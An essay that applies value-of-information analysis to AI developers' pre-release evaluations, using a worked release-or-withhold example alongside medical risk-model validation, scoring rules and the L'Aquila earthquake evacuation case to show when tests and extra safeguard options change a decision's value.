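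Without the test, the developer has to choose one row and accept its total. With the test, it can choose the smaller number in each column. The sum of the smallest numbers in the columns can never be larger than the smallest total, because the developer could always have picked the same row both times. With 20% false positives, releasing is better in both columns, so the test gains nothing. With 10%, the developer switches to withholding in the first column and loses 10.7 there instead of 16, which is where the 5.3 comes from. In Good's notation, f(j, k) is the contribution of action j to expected utility when the result is k, and the theorem follows from

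Σ<sub>k</sub> max<sub>j</sub> f(j, k) ≥ max<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> f(j, k)

The two sides are equal exactly when a single action is best after every result.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. One is that running the test does not change the thing it measures. Skyrms's counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Another assumption is that the decision-maker is certain of updating correctly on the result and then choosing the best action.

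People often fail to update correctly. Amin and colleagues study one common error, treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. Suppose the developer's second evaluation only repeats the first one's questions in a new format, so the two always agree. After two positive results the true probability of danger is still 3.9%, but a developer who takes the tests to be independent will calculate 13.9% and withhold the model. Its expected loss is then 24.6, compared with 20 if it had run no tests. A policy requiring the developer to withhold every flagged model would increase the expected loss by the same amount with just one of these tests, because the developer could not ignore a weak result.

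Good's theorem also concerns a single decision-maker, so it does not cover cases where competitors, attackers or regulators learn of the result and change their behaviour.

### How medical researchers use the method

Medical researchers also use value-of-information analysis to decide how thoroughly to check a prediction model. They are then uncertain about how well the model performs, rather than whether one patient is ill.

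In *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) consider a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Patients with a predicted risk above 2% get more aggressive treatment. The researchers suppose that they have only 500 patients to check the model on. In that sample, the model's net benefit is 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone, so a hospital with no other evidence should use the model. But with so few patients, the ranking could easily be wrong.

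To find out how much that matters, the researchers drew 10,000 new samples from the 500 patients and treated each as a possible version of the truth. In 24.1% of the samples, treating everyone was better than using the model. They calculated how much a hospital would gain in those samples by switching from the model to treating everyone, counted zero for the rest, and averaged. The average gain, a net benefit of 0.0005 per patient, is the value of learning the model's true performance.

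The United States has more than 800,000 heart attacks a year. At that scale, even a value as small as 0.0005 is equivalent to correctly treating 400 more patients who would otherwise die within 30 days, or to avoiding 19,600 needless treatments. Since researchers can often check a model on existing records, Sadatsafavi and colleagues thought collecting more data seemed justified.

The first additional patients are usually worth the most. *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2024) builds a similar model from 1,000 patients and calculates the value of developing it with more data. Adding 1,000 patients would be worth 39 true positives a year across the United States, adding 16,000 would be worth 82, and unlimited data would be worth 89.

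On the classical view of uncertain net benefit, uncertainty matters only when deciding whether to collect more data. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) call this the research decision in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation of risk*. A good decision may require less data than precise estimates do. For a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* that the sample size based on value of information was considerably smaller than the one needed to measure calibration precisely.

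An AI developer faces the same research decision about its evaluations. Suppose it knows that a test has 80% sensitivity but thinks the false positive rate is equally likely to be 10% or 20%. At the average rate of 15%, the test is barely worth using, with a value of 0.35. If the developer could learn the true rate first, it would use the test at 10% and ignore it at 20%, for an average gain of 2.65. Learning the rate would therefore be worth 2.3 (2.65 minus 0.35), several times the test's current value.

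This favours spending more on measuring the error rates of evaluations. However, the heart attack researchers could multiply a tiny gain per decision by 800,000 decisions a year, while a developer makes only a few release decisions. The case for studying an AI evaluation therefore has to rest on the high stakes of each decision, or on many developers using the same test.

### When nobody can defend the prior

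All the figures for the running example depend on a prior of 1%, which is a judgement, not a measured rate. A critic will say that if the prior is arbitrary, so is the 5.3.

Part of the reply is that the developer has to choose anyway. If it accepts the costs in the example and releases the model, it is acting as though the probability of danger were below 5%, whether or not it states a number. But this shows only which side of the threshold its estimate is on, and the value of a test depends on how far the estimate is from the threshold.

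Being unsure of the prior is also not a problem in itself. A developer who thinks 0.1% and 1.9% are equally likely to be right should act on the average, 1%, and the better test is still worth 5.3. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues let experts express such doubts by saying how many observed cases their best guess is worth. The objection is serious because different experts would give very different averages, and nobody can show which is right.

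Sensitivity analysis deals with this by repeating the calculation for each plausible input. These are the results for different priors, with everything else in the example unchanged:

| Prior | Best choice without a test | Perfect information | Test with 20% false positives | Test with 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | release | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | release | 19 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 2% | release | 38 | 10.8 | 20.6 |
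| 5% | tie | 95 | 57 | 66.5 |
| 10% | withhold | 90 | 34 | 43 |
| 20% | withhold | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Information is worth most at the threshold, where the developer's options look equally good. The better test is worth something at any prior between 0.65% and 19.1%, its testing thresholds in Pauker and Kassirer's sense.

Nobody knows the costs either, so they need the same treatment. If releasing a dangerous model cost 20,000 instead of 2,000, the threshold would be 0.5%, and a developer with a 1% prior would withhold the model unless a test came back negative. The test with 20% false positives would then be worth 39.4 instead of nothing. At a cost of 200,000, the test would again be worth nothing, because the developer would withhold the model even after a negative result.

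This kind of table doesn't show what to do when its rows disagree. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) replaces the single probability with the set of all probabilities compatible with the evidence, and calculates the lowest and highest value the information could have across that set. If the lowest value is above the cost of the information, it is worth buying under every probability in the set, and if the highest is below the cost, it is worth buying under none of them. If the cost lies between the two values, the answer depends on an assumption that the evidence cannot settle.

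Iskandar's example is a choice between standard care and a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Defensible sources gave different estimates of how well the drug worked, how often patients needed hospital care and how often they died there, which made twelve combinations. In the reference case, which used one of these combinations, perfect information was worth £329 per patient. Across all twelve and the mixtures between them, its value ranged from £84 to £514, and which treatment was better also changed. Research would be worthwhile under all of these assumptions at £50 per patient and under none of them at £800. At £250, it would be clearly worthwhile in the reference case alone, but not across the full range.

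The same reasoning can settle whether to run an evaluation when experts disagree about releasing the model. Suppose their priors range from 2% to 10%, so that those near the bottom would release it and those near the top would withhold it. The better test is worth at least 20.6 at every prior in that range, so if it costs 15, all of them should want to run it.

If the priors range from 0.01% to 10%, the developer can conclude much less, because the better test may be worth anything from nothing to 66.5. No test can be worth more than 95 for this decision, whatever the prior, so the developer can still rule out any test that costs more. Within this range, the experts only need to agree on whether the probability of catastrophe is far enough above 0.65% for the test to repay its cost.

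A developer with only a range of values still needs a rule for acting on a set of probabilities. One cautious rule, which Iskandar works through in detail, is to choose the option with the best worst case. With priors from 2% to 10%, releasing the model has an expected loss of up to 200, so a developer using this rule withholds it and loses 100. If the developer instead acts on the better test's result, its expected loss is at most 57, so the test is worth 43 to it.

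This kind of caution can make information look more valuable than any single expert would consider it. Iskandar gives the example of two options, each of which gains 1 in a different state of the world and loses 1 in the other. Nothing is known about the probabilities of the two states. For someone who assigns a single probability to each state, perfect information is worth at most 1. The cautious decision-maker values it at 2, because it replaces a worst case of −1 with a certain gain of 1.

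But caution can make a test useless. If the set of priors extended up to 30%, the cautious developer would withhold the model whatever the better test found. In some sequences of choices, a cautious rule can even require people to pay to avoid free evidence, a problem that the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele examine in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016). Iskandar proves that this cannot happen if the decision-maker fixes a plan before seeing the result and is free to choose a plan that ignores the result.

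All of this depends on which probabilities go into the set. Iskandar acknowledges that the set must include every defensible view and leave out the implausible ones, and for AI catastrophes people will argue about which views are which.

A developer can rely less on that argument by improving the test. If the false positive rate fell from 10% to 1% and sensitivity stayed at 80%, the lowest prior at which the test could change the decision would fall from 0.65% to about 0.07%. An expert who puts the risk at 0.1% would then have a reason to want the result, although the test would be worth only about 0.5 at that prior.

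## Why more response options can make an evaluation worth more

An evaluation that cannot change a choice between releasing and withholding a model may still change the choice when there is an option in between. How much the extra option adds to the evaluation's value depends on the probabilities at which the best choice switches once that option is available.

### Expected losses as straight lines

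We can plot each option's expected loss, in millions of dollars, against the probability that the model is dangerous. In the running example, releasing the model has an expected loss of 2,000 times that probability, so its line passes through the origin. Withholding costs 100 at any probability, so its line is flat. Every option's line is straight because its expected loss is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the loss if the model is harmless and the loss if it is dangerous.

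At each probability the developer picks the option with the lowest line, so the best achievable loss follows the lower edge of the lines. That edge climbs steeply to its only bend at 5%, the threshold probability, where the two lines cross, and is flat from there on.

A test replaces the prior with one of two posteriors. Their average, weighted by how often each result occurs, equals the prior. Consider the straight line between the points on the edge above the two posteriors. At the prior, the line's height is the expected loss with the test, and its distance below the edge is what the test is worth.

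The test with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate moves a 1% prior to 0.25% after a negative result or 3.9% after a positive one. The edge is straight between those two points, so the joining line coincides with it and the test is worth nothing. With a 10% false positive rate, the posteriors are 0.22% and 7.5%. The edge bends between these points, and at 1% the joining line passes 5.3 below it, so the test is worth 5.3.

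Information is worth nothing unless it can change the choice. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) proves this rule for any number of options and states of the world. The paper uses payoffs instead of losses, so its graph is upside down compared with a graph of losses.

### Adding a safeguard

Suppose the developer can also release the model with a safeguard that adds 10 to the loss and removes 80% of the harm. The loss is then 10 if the model is harmless and 410 if it is dangerous, so the expected loss is 10 + 400p. This equals the expected loss from releasing without the safeguard when p is 0.625%, and the loss from withholding when p is 22.5%. The developer should therefore release the model as it is below 0.625%, use the safeguard between 0.625% and 22.5%, and withhold the model above 22.5%.

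At the 1% prior, the safeguard has the lowest expected loss, 14. This is what each action contributes to the expected loss after each result of the weaker test, the one with 20% false positives:

| Action | If the result is positive | If the result is negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safeguard | 5.26 | 8.74 | 14 |
| Withhold | 20.6 | 79.4 | 100 |

The developer should use the safeguard after a positive result and release the model without it after a negative one. Its expected loss is then 5.26 + 4 = 9.26. Without the test it is 14, so the test, which was worth nothing before, is now worth 4.74.

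The expected loss is 10.74 lower than if the model were released untested and without the safeguard. The safeguard would have reduced the loss by 6 even without an evaluation, so the value of the evaluation is only the remaining 4.74. Anyone who argues that finer response options make evaluations useful has to separate these two amounts.

The 4.74 comes from using the safeguard on fewer models. Without the test, the developer would put the safeguard on every model. The test lets the developer leave it off the 79.4% of models that pass, which saves 7.94. Some of those models are dangerous, and leaving them unprotected raises the expected harm from dangerous models by 3.2, from 4 to 7.2. A regulator who cared only about that harm would prefer the developer to skip the test and protect every model.

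The safeguard also allows a test to be useful with a much higher false positive rate. When the developer could only release or withhold, a test with 80% sensitivity was useful only if its false positive rate was below about 15%, because a positive result had to raise the estimate from 1% to above 5%. With the safeguard available, a negative result only has to lower the estimate from 1% to below 0.625%, which a test with the same sensitivity can do with any false positive rate up to about 68%.

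### Options move the bends

It is tempting to conclude that a third option helps because it adds a second bend. That is only partly right. The value of a test can be calculated one bend at a time:

value of the test = sum over bends of (change in slope at the bend) × (average distance by which the results carry the estimate past the bend)

A result that leaves the estimate on the same side of the bend as the prior counts as zero distance. With the safeguard, the slope of the edge falls from 2,000 to 400 at 0.625%, a change of 1,600. On the weaker test, 79.4% of models get a negative result, which lowers the estimate to 0.25%, about 0.37 percentage points past that bend. The average distance is therefore about 0.3 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1,600 gives the 4.74. Neither result moves the estimate as far as the bend at 22.5%, so that bend adds nothing.

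With or without the safeguard, the slope falls by a total of 2,000 between the steep line for release and the flat line for withholding. The safeguard splits the single bend at 5% in two. Four fifths of the fall in slope now happens at 0.625%, which a weak test's results can cross, and the rest happens at 22.5%, which they can't. An added option makes a test more valuable if it moves the bending to where the test's results can cross it, and it can make the test less valuable if the results already crossed the old bend.

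### A safeguard of adjustable strength

Many real safeguards have a dial, such as the cutoff at which a classifier blocks a request. Suppose that, instead of the fixed safeguard, the developer has a filter that can remove any share s of the harm at a cost of 100s². At s = 0 this is the same as releasing the model, and at s = 1 it costs 100 and removes all the harm, like withholding it. The expected loss is

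100s² + 2,000p(1 − s)

Making the filter slightly stronger adds cost at a rate of 200s and removes expected harm at a rate of 2,000p. The two are equal when s = 10p, so at the 1% prior the developer should remove 10% of the harm, and at 10% or above it should remove all of it. If the developer always chooses the best strength, its expected loss for probabilities up to 10% is

L(p) = 2,000p − 10,000p²

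This is a smooth curve with no corners. Its slope falls by the same 2,000 as before, but the bending is spread evenly between 0 and 10%. Any change in the estimate within that range now changes the best response a little, so any informative test has some value. For small updates on a smooth curve, with q as the posterior, that value is roughly

½ × |L″(p)| × Var(q)

that is, half the curvature times the variance of the posterior. Here the curvature is 20,000, and because the curve is a parabola the formula is exact as long as both posteriors are below 10%.

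The next table compares the three sets of options at the 1% prior. The "feeble test" has 50% sensitivity and a 40% false positive rate, so it moves the estimate only to 1.25% after a positive result or 0.83% after a negative one.

| Options | Feeble test | Test with 20% false positives | Test with 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or withhold | 0 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Release, safeguard or withhold | 0 | 4.74 | 5.73 |
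| Adjustable filter | 0.04 | 2.16 | 5.03 |

The adjustable filter is the finest set of options and the only one that gives the feeble test any value, but that value is about $41,000, which may not cover the cost of running the test. For the test with 20% false positives, one fixed safeguard is worth more than twice as much as the adjustable filter, because the safeguard is cheap for what it does (removing 80% of the harm with the filter would cost 64) and most of its bending is close to the developer's prior. The best test is worth about 5 whichever options the developer has.

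So finer response options matter most for moderately accurate tests, and one good option in the right place can add more value than many mediocre ones. Better options and better tests are also partly substitutes in this example. Halving the false positive rate alone raises the value from 0 to 5.3, and adding the safeguard alone raises it to 4.74, but doing both raises it only to 5.73.

### What a small amount of information is worth

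In 1984, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a result that seemed to count against buying very small amounts of information. As *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) summarises it, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero in a seemingly general model. Free information never hurts an ideal decision-maker, so unless the information is useless, its value must at some point grow faster than its quantity. If this were always true, a slightly informative evaluation would be a bad purchase even where a very informative one was a good purchase.

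De Lara and Gossner show that the value of an evaluation depends on the response options available. They distinguish three situations, which the running example can illustrate. In each, suppose a test is equally likely to raise or lower the risk estimate by 0.1 percentage points.

- A confident decision-maker has one option that is clearly best. The developer who can only release or withhold and whose prior is 1% is in this position, and the test is worth nothing to it.
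- An undecided decision-maker is indifferent between two options. If the same developer had a prior of 5%, the test would be worth $1 million, and a test that moved the estimate half as far would be worth half as much.
- A flexible decision-maker adjusts its response smoothly. For the developer with the adjustable filter and a 1% prior, the test is worth $10,000, and a test that moved the estimate half as far would be worth a quarter as much.

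A small update is worth far more to a developer with coarse options who happens to be at the threshold between two of them than to a developer with a perfectly smooth range of options. Away from a threshold, a small update is worth nothing to the developer with coarse options but still worth something to the one with a smooth range.

One decision-maker can be in all three situations at different probabilities. In De Lara and Gossner's example, a person buying insurance can choose any amount of cover but has to pay a fixed fee on top of the premium. Below a certain risk of loss, about 33% with their figures, the person should buy none, because a small policy would not be worth the fee. A small piece of news therefore has no value there. At 33% the person is undecided, and above it they adjust their cover as the risk changes. An AI developer that has to build a monitoring system before it can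 adjust the level of monitoring faces a similar fixed cost, so being able to adjust a response by any amount does not guarantee that small updates matter.

The marginal value also depends on how the evidence arrives. De Lara and Gossner first consider an observer watching a noisy measurement that drifts upwards in only one of two states of the world. Over a short time, the typical change in the observer's estimate is proportional to the square root of the time. A flexible observer's gain depends on the square of that change, so the value per minute stays positive and finite as the time shrinks to zero. The value per minute grows without limit for an undecided observer and, as Radner and Stiglitz found, is zero for a confident one.

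Evidence can also come in rare, large pieces. Suppose a signal arrives at random moments, more often in one state than in the other. A short observation will usually produce no signal, but any signal that does arrive moves the estimate by a fixed amount. If one signal is enough to move the estimate past the threshold, even a confident observer gets positive value from the first minute. Searching for a single working route to an attack produces roughly this kind of evidence, whereas adding a few questions to a long exam is more like watching the noisy measurement. A developer with coarse options would therefore have more reason to add an hour of searching than a few more questions.

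*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition under which the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero, whatever the decision-maker's options and preferences. The condition is that the average movement in the estimate shrinks faster than the quantity of information does. But how to measure that quantity is partly a matter of choice. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that with one natural measure, the value of information has diminishing returns throughout. The Radner-Stiglitz result is therefore weak grounds for dismissing small evaluations in general. The value of a particular test still depends on whether it can move the estimate across a bend.

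### Adding up many decisions

So far the developer has chosen one response from a list, but it can also use one evaluation for several separate decisions, such as how to release a model and whether to brief a government health agency. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) proves that information is worth more in one decision problem than in another exactly when the first amounts to the second plus a further decision, with the payoffs of the two added together. Adding a decision in this way never makes a test less valuable, but adding options within a single decision could.

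Medical researchers have worked out how to measure a prediction's usefulness for many decisions at once. A doctor who knows a patient's risk of a heart attack may give advice on diet, refer the patient to a programme for smokers, prescribe statins and schedule more check-ups, each at a different level of risk. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues explain that the net benefits at these thresholds can't simply be added together, because net benefit is measured in true positives and a true positive is worth a different amount for each treatment. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as many heart attacks as statins do, its net benefit has to be halved before it can be added to the net benefit for statins.

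Two thresholds can be almost equal and still deserve very different weights. In another of their examples, half of a population has a threshold of 10% and the diagnosis makes hardly any difference to them, while the other half has a threshold of 11% and the diagnosis is a matter of life and death. A plain average would give both groups' decisions equal weight.

The running example has the same problem. Releasing a dangerous model with the safeguard instead of without it saves 1,590, and withholding the model altogether saves only a further 310. Adding a test's net benefit at 0.625% to its net benefit at 22.5% therefore requires giving the first about five times the weight of the second.

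For a continuum of decisions, the sum becomes an integral over all thresholds t:

NB<sub>cont</sub> = ∫ ω(t) × [TP(t)/t − FP(t)/(1 − t)] dt

TP(t) and FP(t) are the shares of true and false positives among all patients when doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above t. If B is the benefit of treating a true positive at that threshold and H the harm of treating a false positive, the weight is

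ω = 1 / (1/B + 1/H)

This weight is large only if both B and H are large. A treatment that does a lot of good and almost no harm gets a small weight, because the doctor can give it to nearly everyone and hardly needs a prediction.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on two models that predict heart disease, using data from a long-running study in Framingham, Massachusetts. One used only facts that patients can easily report, and the other used more predictors. After talking to a clinician, the researchers chose weights that rose towards a 10% risk, the level at which British doctors start to prescribe statins. For the advice and monitoring that come before statins, the larger model was better by the equivalent of 0.5 true positives per 100 people, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 0.8. The researchers recommend reporting the measure alongside the decision curve, because the weights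 depend on judgement and a single total doesn't show whether one model is better at low thresholds and another at high ones.

### Scoring rules as mixtures of decisions

With particular weights, the continuous net benefit corresponds to two familiar measures of accuracy. If ω is 1 at every threshold, the difference in continuous net benefit between two models equals the difference in their log-likelihoods. A model's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to what happened. If ω is t(1 − t), the difference in continuous net benefit is half the difference in the models' Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

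These are cases of a theorem from Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Schervish showed that, under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of losses from yes-or-no decisions at different thresholds. The philosopher Levinstein describes this as averaging over the good and bad decisions a person might make based on a belief.

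*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives the Brier score by adding up the losses of people who use the same forecast but have different thresholds for acting. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of x, and each person acts if x is above their threshold θ, with people at every possible threshold from 0 to 1. If the event does not happen, everyone with a threshold below x has acted needlessly, and if each of them loses 2θ, the losses add up to x². If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above x has failed to act, and if each of them loses 2(1 − θ), the losses add up to (1 − x)². In either case, the total is the Brier score for that forecast.

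In Schervish's form, the Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, and the logarithmic score gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that the logarithmic score therefore gives more weight to rare decisions with severe consequences. The weights in Schervish's form differ from the ones above by a factor of t(1 − t) because his form measures the loss at each threshold in different units.

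The choice of score matters a great deal for forecasts of AI catastrophes. Suppose the true probability that a model is dangerous is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. By the Brier score, this is no worse than saying 49.1% when the truth is 50%, since both forecasts are off by 0.9 percentage points. By the logarithmic score, it is almost 90 times as bad. In the running example, the 0.1% forecast would have led the developer to omit a safeguard it should have used. The 49.1% forecast would not have changed the developer's decision, because it should withhold the model at either 49.1% or 50%.

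The two scores can also rank forecasters differently, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives a real example. It finds no obvious general reason to prefer one proper score to another. A particular decision-maker can have a reason, though, because the weights a score gives to different thresholds should reflect the responses available. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) adapts the Brier score in this way for medicine, with more weight on the thresholds that matter to doctors. Scoring forecasts for the developer in the running example would require only two thresholds, 0.625% and 22.5%.

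### Whether to evacuate L'Aquila

Earthquake forecasting is a real case in which the probability of a rare catastrophe can change by a large factor and more than one response is available. On 6 April 2009, after three months of smaller tremors, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck the Italian city of L'Aquila and killed 309 people. In 2010, Thomas van Stiphout, Stefan Wiemer and Warner Marzocchi published a study of whether the tremors would have justified an evacuation. *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions* (2009) had outlined their method, which combines a forecast of further earthquakes with an estimate of how many people would die in each class of building, then compares the expected deaths with the cost of evacuation.

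The threshold probability here is the cost of evacuating divided by the loss it would prevent. *Predictability experiments of earthquakes in Italy*, a set of slides by Zechar, Wiemer and colleagues, gives figures from the analysis. The evacuation covered only the two most vulnerable classes of building and cost €500 per person per day, including lost work, food and lodging. The researchers valued each life saved at €1 million and estimated that an earthquake of this size would kill between 297 and 596 people, most probably 430. The evacuation was still not worthwhile on the evening before the earthquake struck.

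At those prices, moving one person for a day is worthwhile only if that person's chance of dying that day is above 0.05%. Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), who redid the analysis in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, put the ordinary daily probability of such an earthquake at 0.002%. Under standard forecasting models, it rose to between 0.005% and 0.01% just before the event. Even if the earthquake were certain to kill everyone in a building, a resident's risk would have been at most 0.01%, a fifth of the threshold, so no building would have been worth evacuating at €500 per person per day.

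Targeting an evacuation at the people most at risk greatly raises the cost per person at which it is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that an earthquake would kill 0.5% of all residents but 5% of those in the weakest buildings. Emptying only those buildings would then be worthwhile at ten times the cost per person that would justify emptying the whole city. But with an earthquake probability of 0.01%, the limit rises only from 50 cents to €5 per person per day, which is too little to house and feed an evacuee.

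Gulia and colleagues changed both the forecast and the response. Standard models assume that the ratio of large to small tremors stays constant, but the share of larger ones rose sharply before the L'Aquila earthquake. Accounting for this raised the daily probability to about 0.45%, more than 200 times the ordinary level. They also limited the evacuation to the weakest class of building, with walls of dry stone, clay or adobe. Three days before the earthquake, the risk in those buildings passed the threshold for an evacuation costing $50 per person per day, with a life valued at $1 million.

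In the running example, adding a safeguard was enough to make a weak test useful, but in L'Aquila, targeting the evacuation was not enough without a better forecast. That better forecast is far from proven. Gulia and colleagues chose a sequence of tremors that they knew had ended in disaster, and they acknowledge that the method needs testing on many other sequences, including ones that did not end in disaster. Until then, its false positive rate is unknown.

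Finer geographical targeting helped in a simulation of a large earthquake in Basel. Herrmann, Zechar and Wiemer (2014), in *Time-varying loss forecast for an earthquake scenario in Basel, Switzerland*, calculated that one minute after the main shock, a person's chance of dying in the next 24 hours would be 41,000 times the long-term average, but still only 0.04%. Using detailed data on settlements, they found that evacuation could be justified in certain districts at that point, though nowhere before the main shock.

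Responses cheaper than evacuation can be worthwhile at even lower probabilities. ICEF (2011), an international commission on earthquake forecasting that reported after the disaster, lists several, including extra monitoring, putting emergency services on alert and telling the public that the risk has risen. At a daily probability of 0.45%, a response is worthwhile if it costs less than about 1/220 of the loss it would prevent. At 0.01%, the limit falls to 1/10,000 of that loss, which an alert to the fire brigade might still meet.

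Even inexpensive responses can damage public trust, which is easy to overlook. If authorities acted every time the daily probability of an earthquake reached 0.45%, no earthquake would occur that day more than 99% of the time. ICEF warns that the public may see such alarms as an overreaction and stop trusting the people who issue them.

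## When more response options make an evaluation worth less

The safeguard that made a weak test useful at a 1% prior makes the same test worthless at a 5% prior. In the running example, 5% is the threshold probability, so releasing the model and withholding it both have an expected loss of 100, in millions of dollars. The test with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate flags 23% of such models. A positive result raises the estimate to 17.4%, and a negative one lowers it to 1.3%. This is what each action contributes to the expected loss:

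| Action | If the result is positive | If the result is negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safeguard | 18.3 | 11.7 | 30 |
| Withhold | 23 | 77 | 100 |

A developer that can only release or withhold should withhold after a positive result and release after a negative one. Its expected loss is then 23 + 20 = 43, so the test is worth 57. If the safeguard is also available, the developer should use it whatever the test finds, because it has the lowest number in both columns. The test is then worth nothing.

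The evaluation is worth 57 without fine-grained options and zero once they are added. So evaluations can have value without fine-grained options, and adding finer options doesn't always make them worth more.

### A worthless test and a better outcome

The developer is still better off with the safeguard. It loses 30 with the safeguard and no test, compared with 43 with the test and no safeguard. Expected harm from dangerous models accounts for 20 of the loss in both cases, so a regulator who cared only about that harm would be indifferent. The difference comes from the response, since the developer loses 10 by putting the safeguard on every model and 23 by withholding the flagged ones.

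A good new option can make a test less valuable because it improves what the developer would do without testing. Anyone choosing between two sets of options should therefore compare their expected losses, not how valuable each set makes an evaluation. Leaving out a good option also overstates the value of information. At the 5% prior, perfect information is worth 95 to a developer that can only release or withhold, but 25 to one that also has the safeguard.

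The next table repeats the comparison for other priors, using the test with 20% false positives throughout.

| Prior | Test's value without the safeguard | Test's value with the safeguard | Loss with the test only | Loss with the test and the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 4.4 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 0 | 4.7 | 20 | 9.3 |
| 2% | 10.8 | 1.5 | 29.2 | 16.5 |
| 5% | 57 | 0 | 43 | 30 |
| 10% | 34 | 8.6 | 66 | 41.4 |
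| 20% | 0 | 35.2 | 100 | 54.8 |
| 30% | 0 | 31.8 | 100 | 68.2 |

The safeguard lowers the test's value at priors between about 1.5% and 13.5%. Outside that range, it raises the value or leaves it at zero. The expected loss is lower with the safeguard in every row. An extra option can never raise the expected loss for an ideal decision-maker, because they can ignore the option.

*The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* explains this pattern by showing that the more strongly a decision-maker prefers one option beforehand, the less information is worth. At 5%, releasing and withholding are tied, but the safeguard beats both by 70, so adding it makes the test worth less. At 20%, withholding beats releasing by 300, but adding the safeguard cuts the gap between the two best options to 10, so the test becomes worth 35.2.

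### Removing an option to encourage testing

If a good middle option makes testing less valuable, a developer that has one may not bother to test. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, studies an agent who collects information and then acts on behalf of another person. The two agree about which action is best once the facts are known. The other person can still gain by forbidding or penalising intermediate actions, which are the best choices when information is poor, because the agent then has more reason to collect information.

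The running example can produce this result. Suppose a much better test, with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, costs the developer 50. At the 5% prior, the test is worth only 23.1 if the developer has the safeguard, so the developer will skip it and lose 30. Without the safeguard, the test is worth 93.1, so the developer will buy it. The developer's expected loss then falls to 6.9, excluding the test's price, so a regulator who ignored that price would want to ban the safeguard.

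That is a weak argument for coarse options in AI policy. With the price of the test included, the ban raises the total loss from 30 to 56.9. A regulator who can check whether a developer has run the test can also require it and leave the safeguard available. Whitmeyer (2022) points out in *Making Information More Valuable* that the person removing the options in Szalay's model knows the agent's prior and how the agent gathers information. If the regulator misjudged the price and the test cost 95, the developer would skip it even with the safeguard banned, and the ban would only raise the loss from 30 to 100.

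### Why there is no general rule

Economists have known for decades that having more options does not always make information more valuable. Hilton's 1981 paper, *The Determinants of Information Value*, found that some attributes of an information source consistently raise or lower its value, but that attributes of the decision-maker and of the decision setting, which includes the set of available actions, do not.

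Different measures of that value can give different results. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* reports that Hilton considered the gain in expected utility, the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept, and found no general relation between the value of information and risk aversion. The developer in the running example cares only about expected dollars, so the three measures agree. The fall from 57 to zero therefore does not result from attitudes to risk or the choice of measure.

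Hilton's result shows only that extra options do not always make information more valuable. Whitmeyer identifies two conditions under which they reliably do.

One condition applies when the prior is fixed. If the option that was best without a test is still best after the developer gains new options, no test can lose value, because the expected loss without the test stays the same and the loss after each result can only stay the same or fall. At a prior of 0.5%, for example, the developer would release the model untested whether or not the safeguard was available, and making it available raises the test's value from 0 to 4.4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At the 1% prior, the safeguard replaced release as the best choice without a test, and the test still gained value.

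*The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility* states that information under limited flexibility is never worth more than perfect information under full flexibility. This limit holds if flexibility means freedom to change course after the result and the choice made without information stays the same. It fails when an added option changes that choice. At the 5% prior, for example, the imperfect test is worth 57 without the safeguard, while perfect information is worth only 25 with it.

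Under Whitmeyer's other condition, a new option will not lower the value of any test at any prior if it becomes the best choice only at probabilities where one particular existing option was best. Whitmeyer calls such an option refining. In his example, a doctor treating a hand that may be sprained or broken can do nothing or apply a cast. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, any information is useful. If an insurer then agrees to cover exercises, which are better than doing nothing for a break but worse for a sprain, exercises become the best choice when the doctor is unsure, and weak evidence no longer changes the treatment. If the insurer instead covers surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident that the bone is broken and displaced, no information loses value.

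Like the exercises, the safeguard in the running example replaces a different option at each end of its range. It replaces release between 0.625% and 5%, and withholding between 5% and 22.5%. When a model is either dangerous or harmless and nothing else matters, every useful in-between option does the same. Two straight loss lines cross only once, so an option that is best over a middle range must take over from a different option at each end. Every such option therefore makes some test less valuable at some prior. People who ask for finer responses usually have these options in mind.

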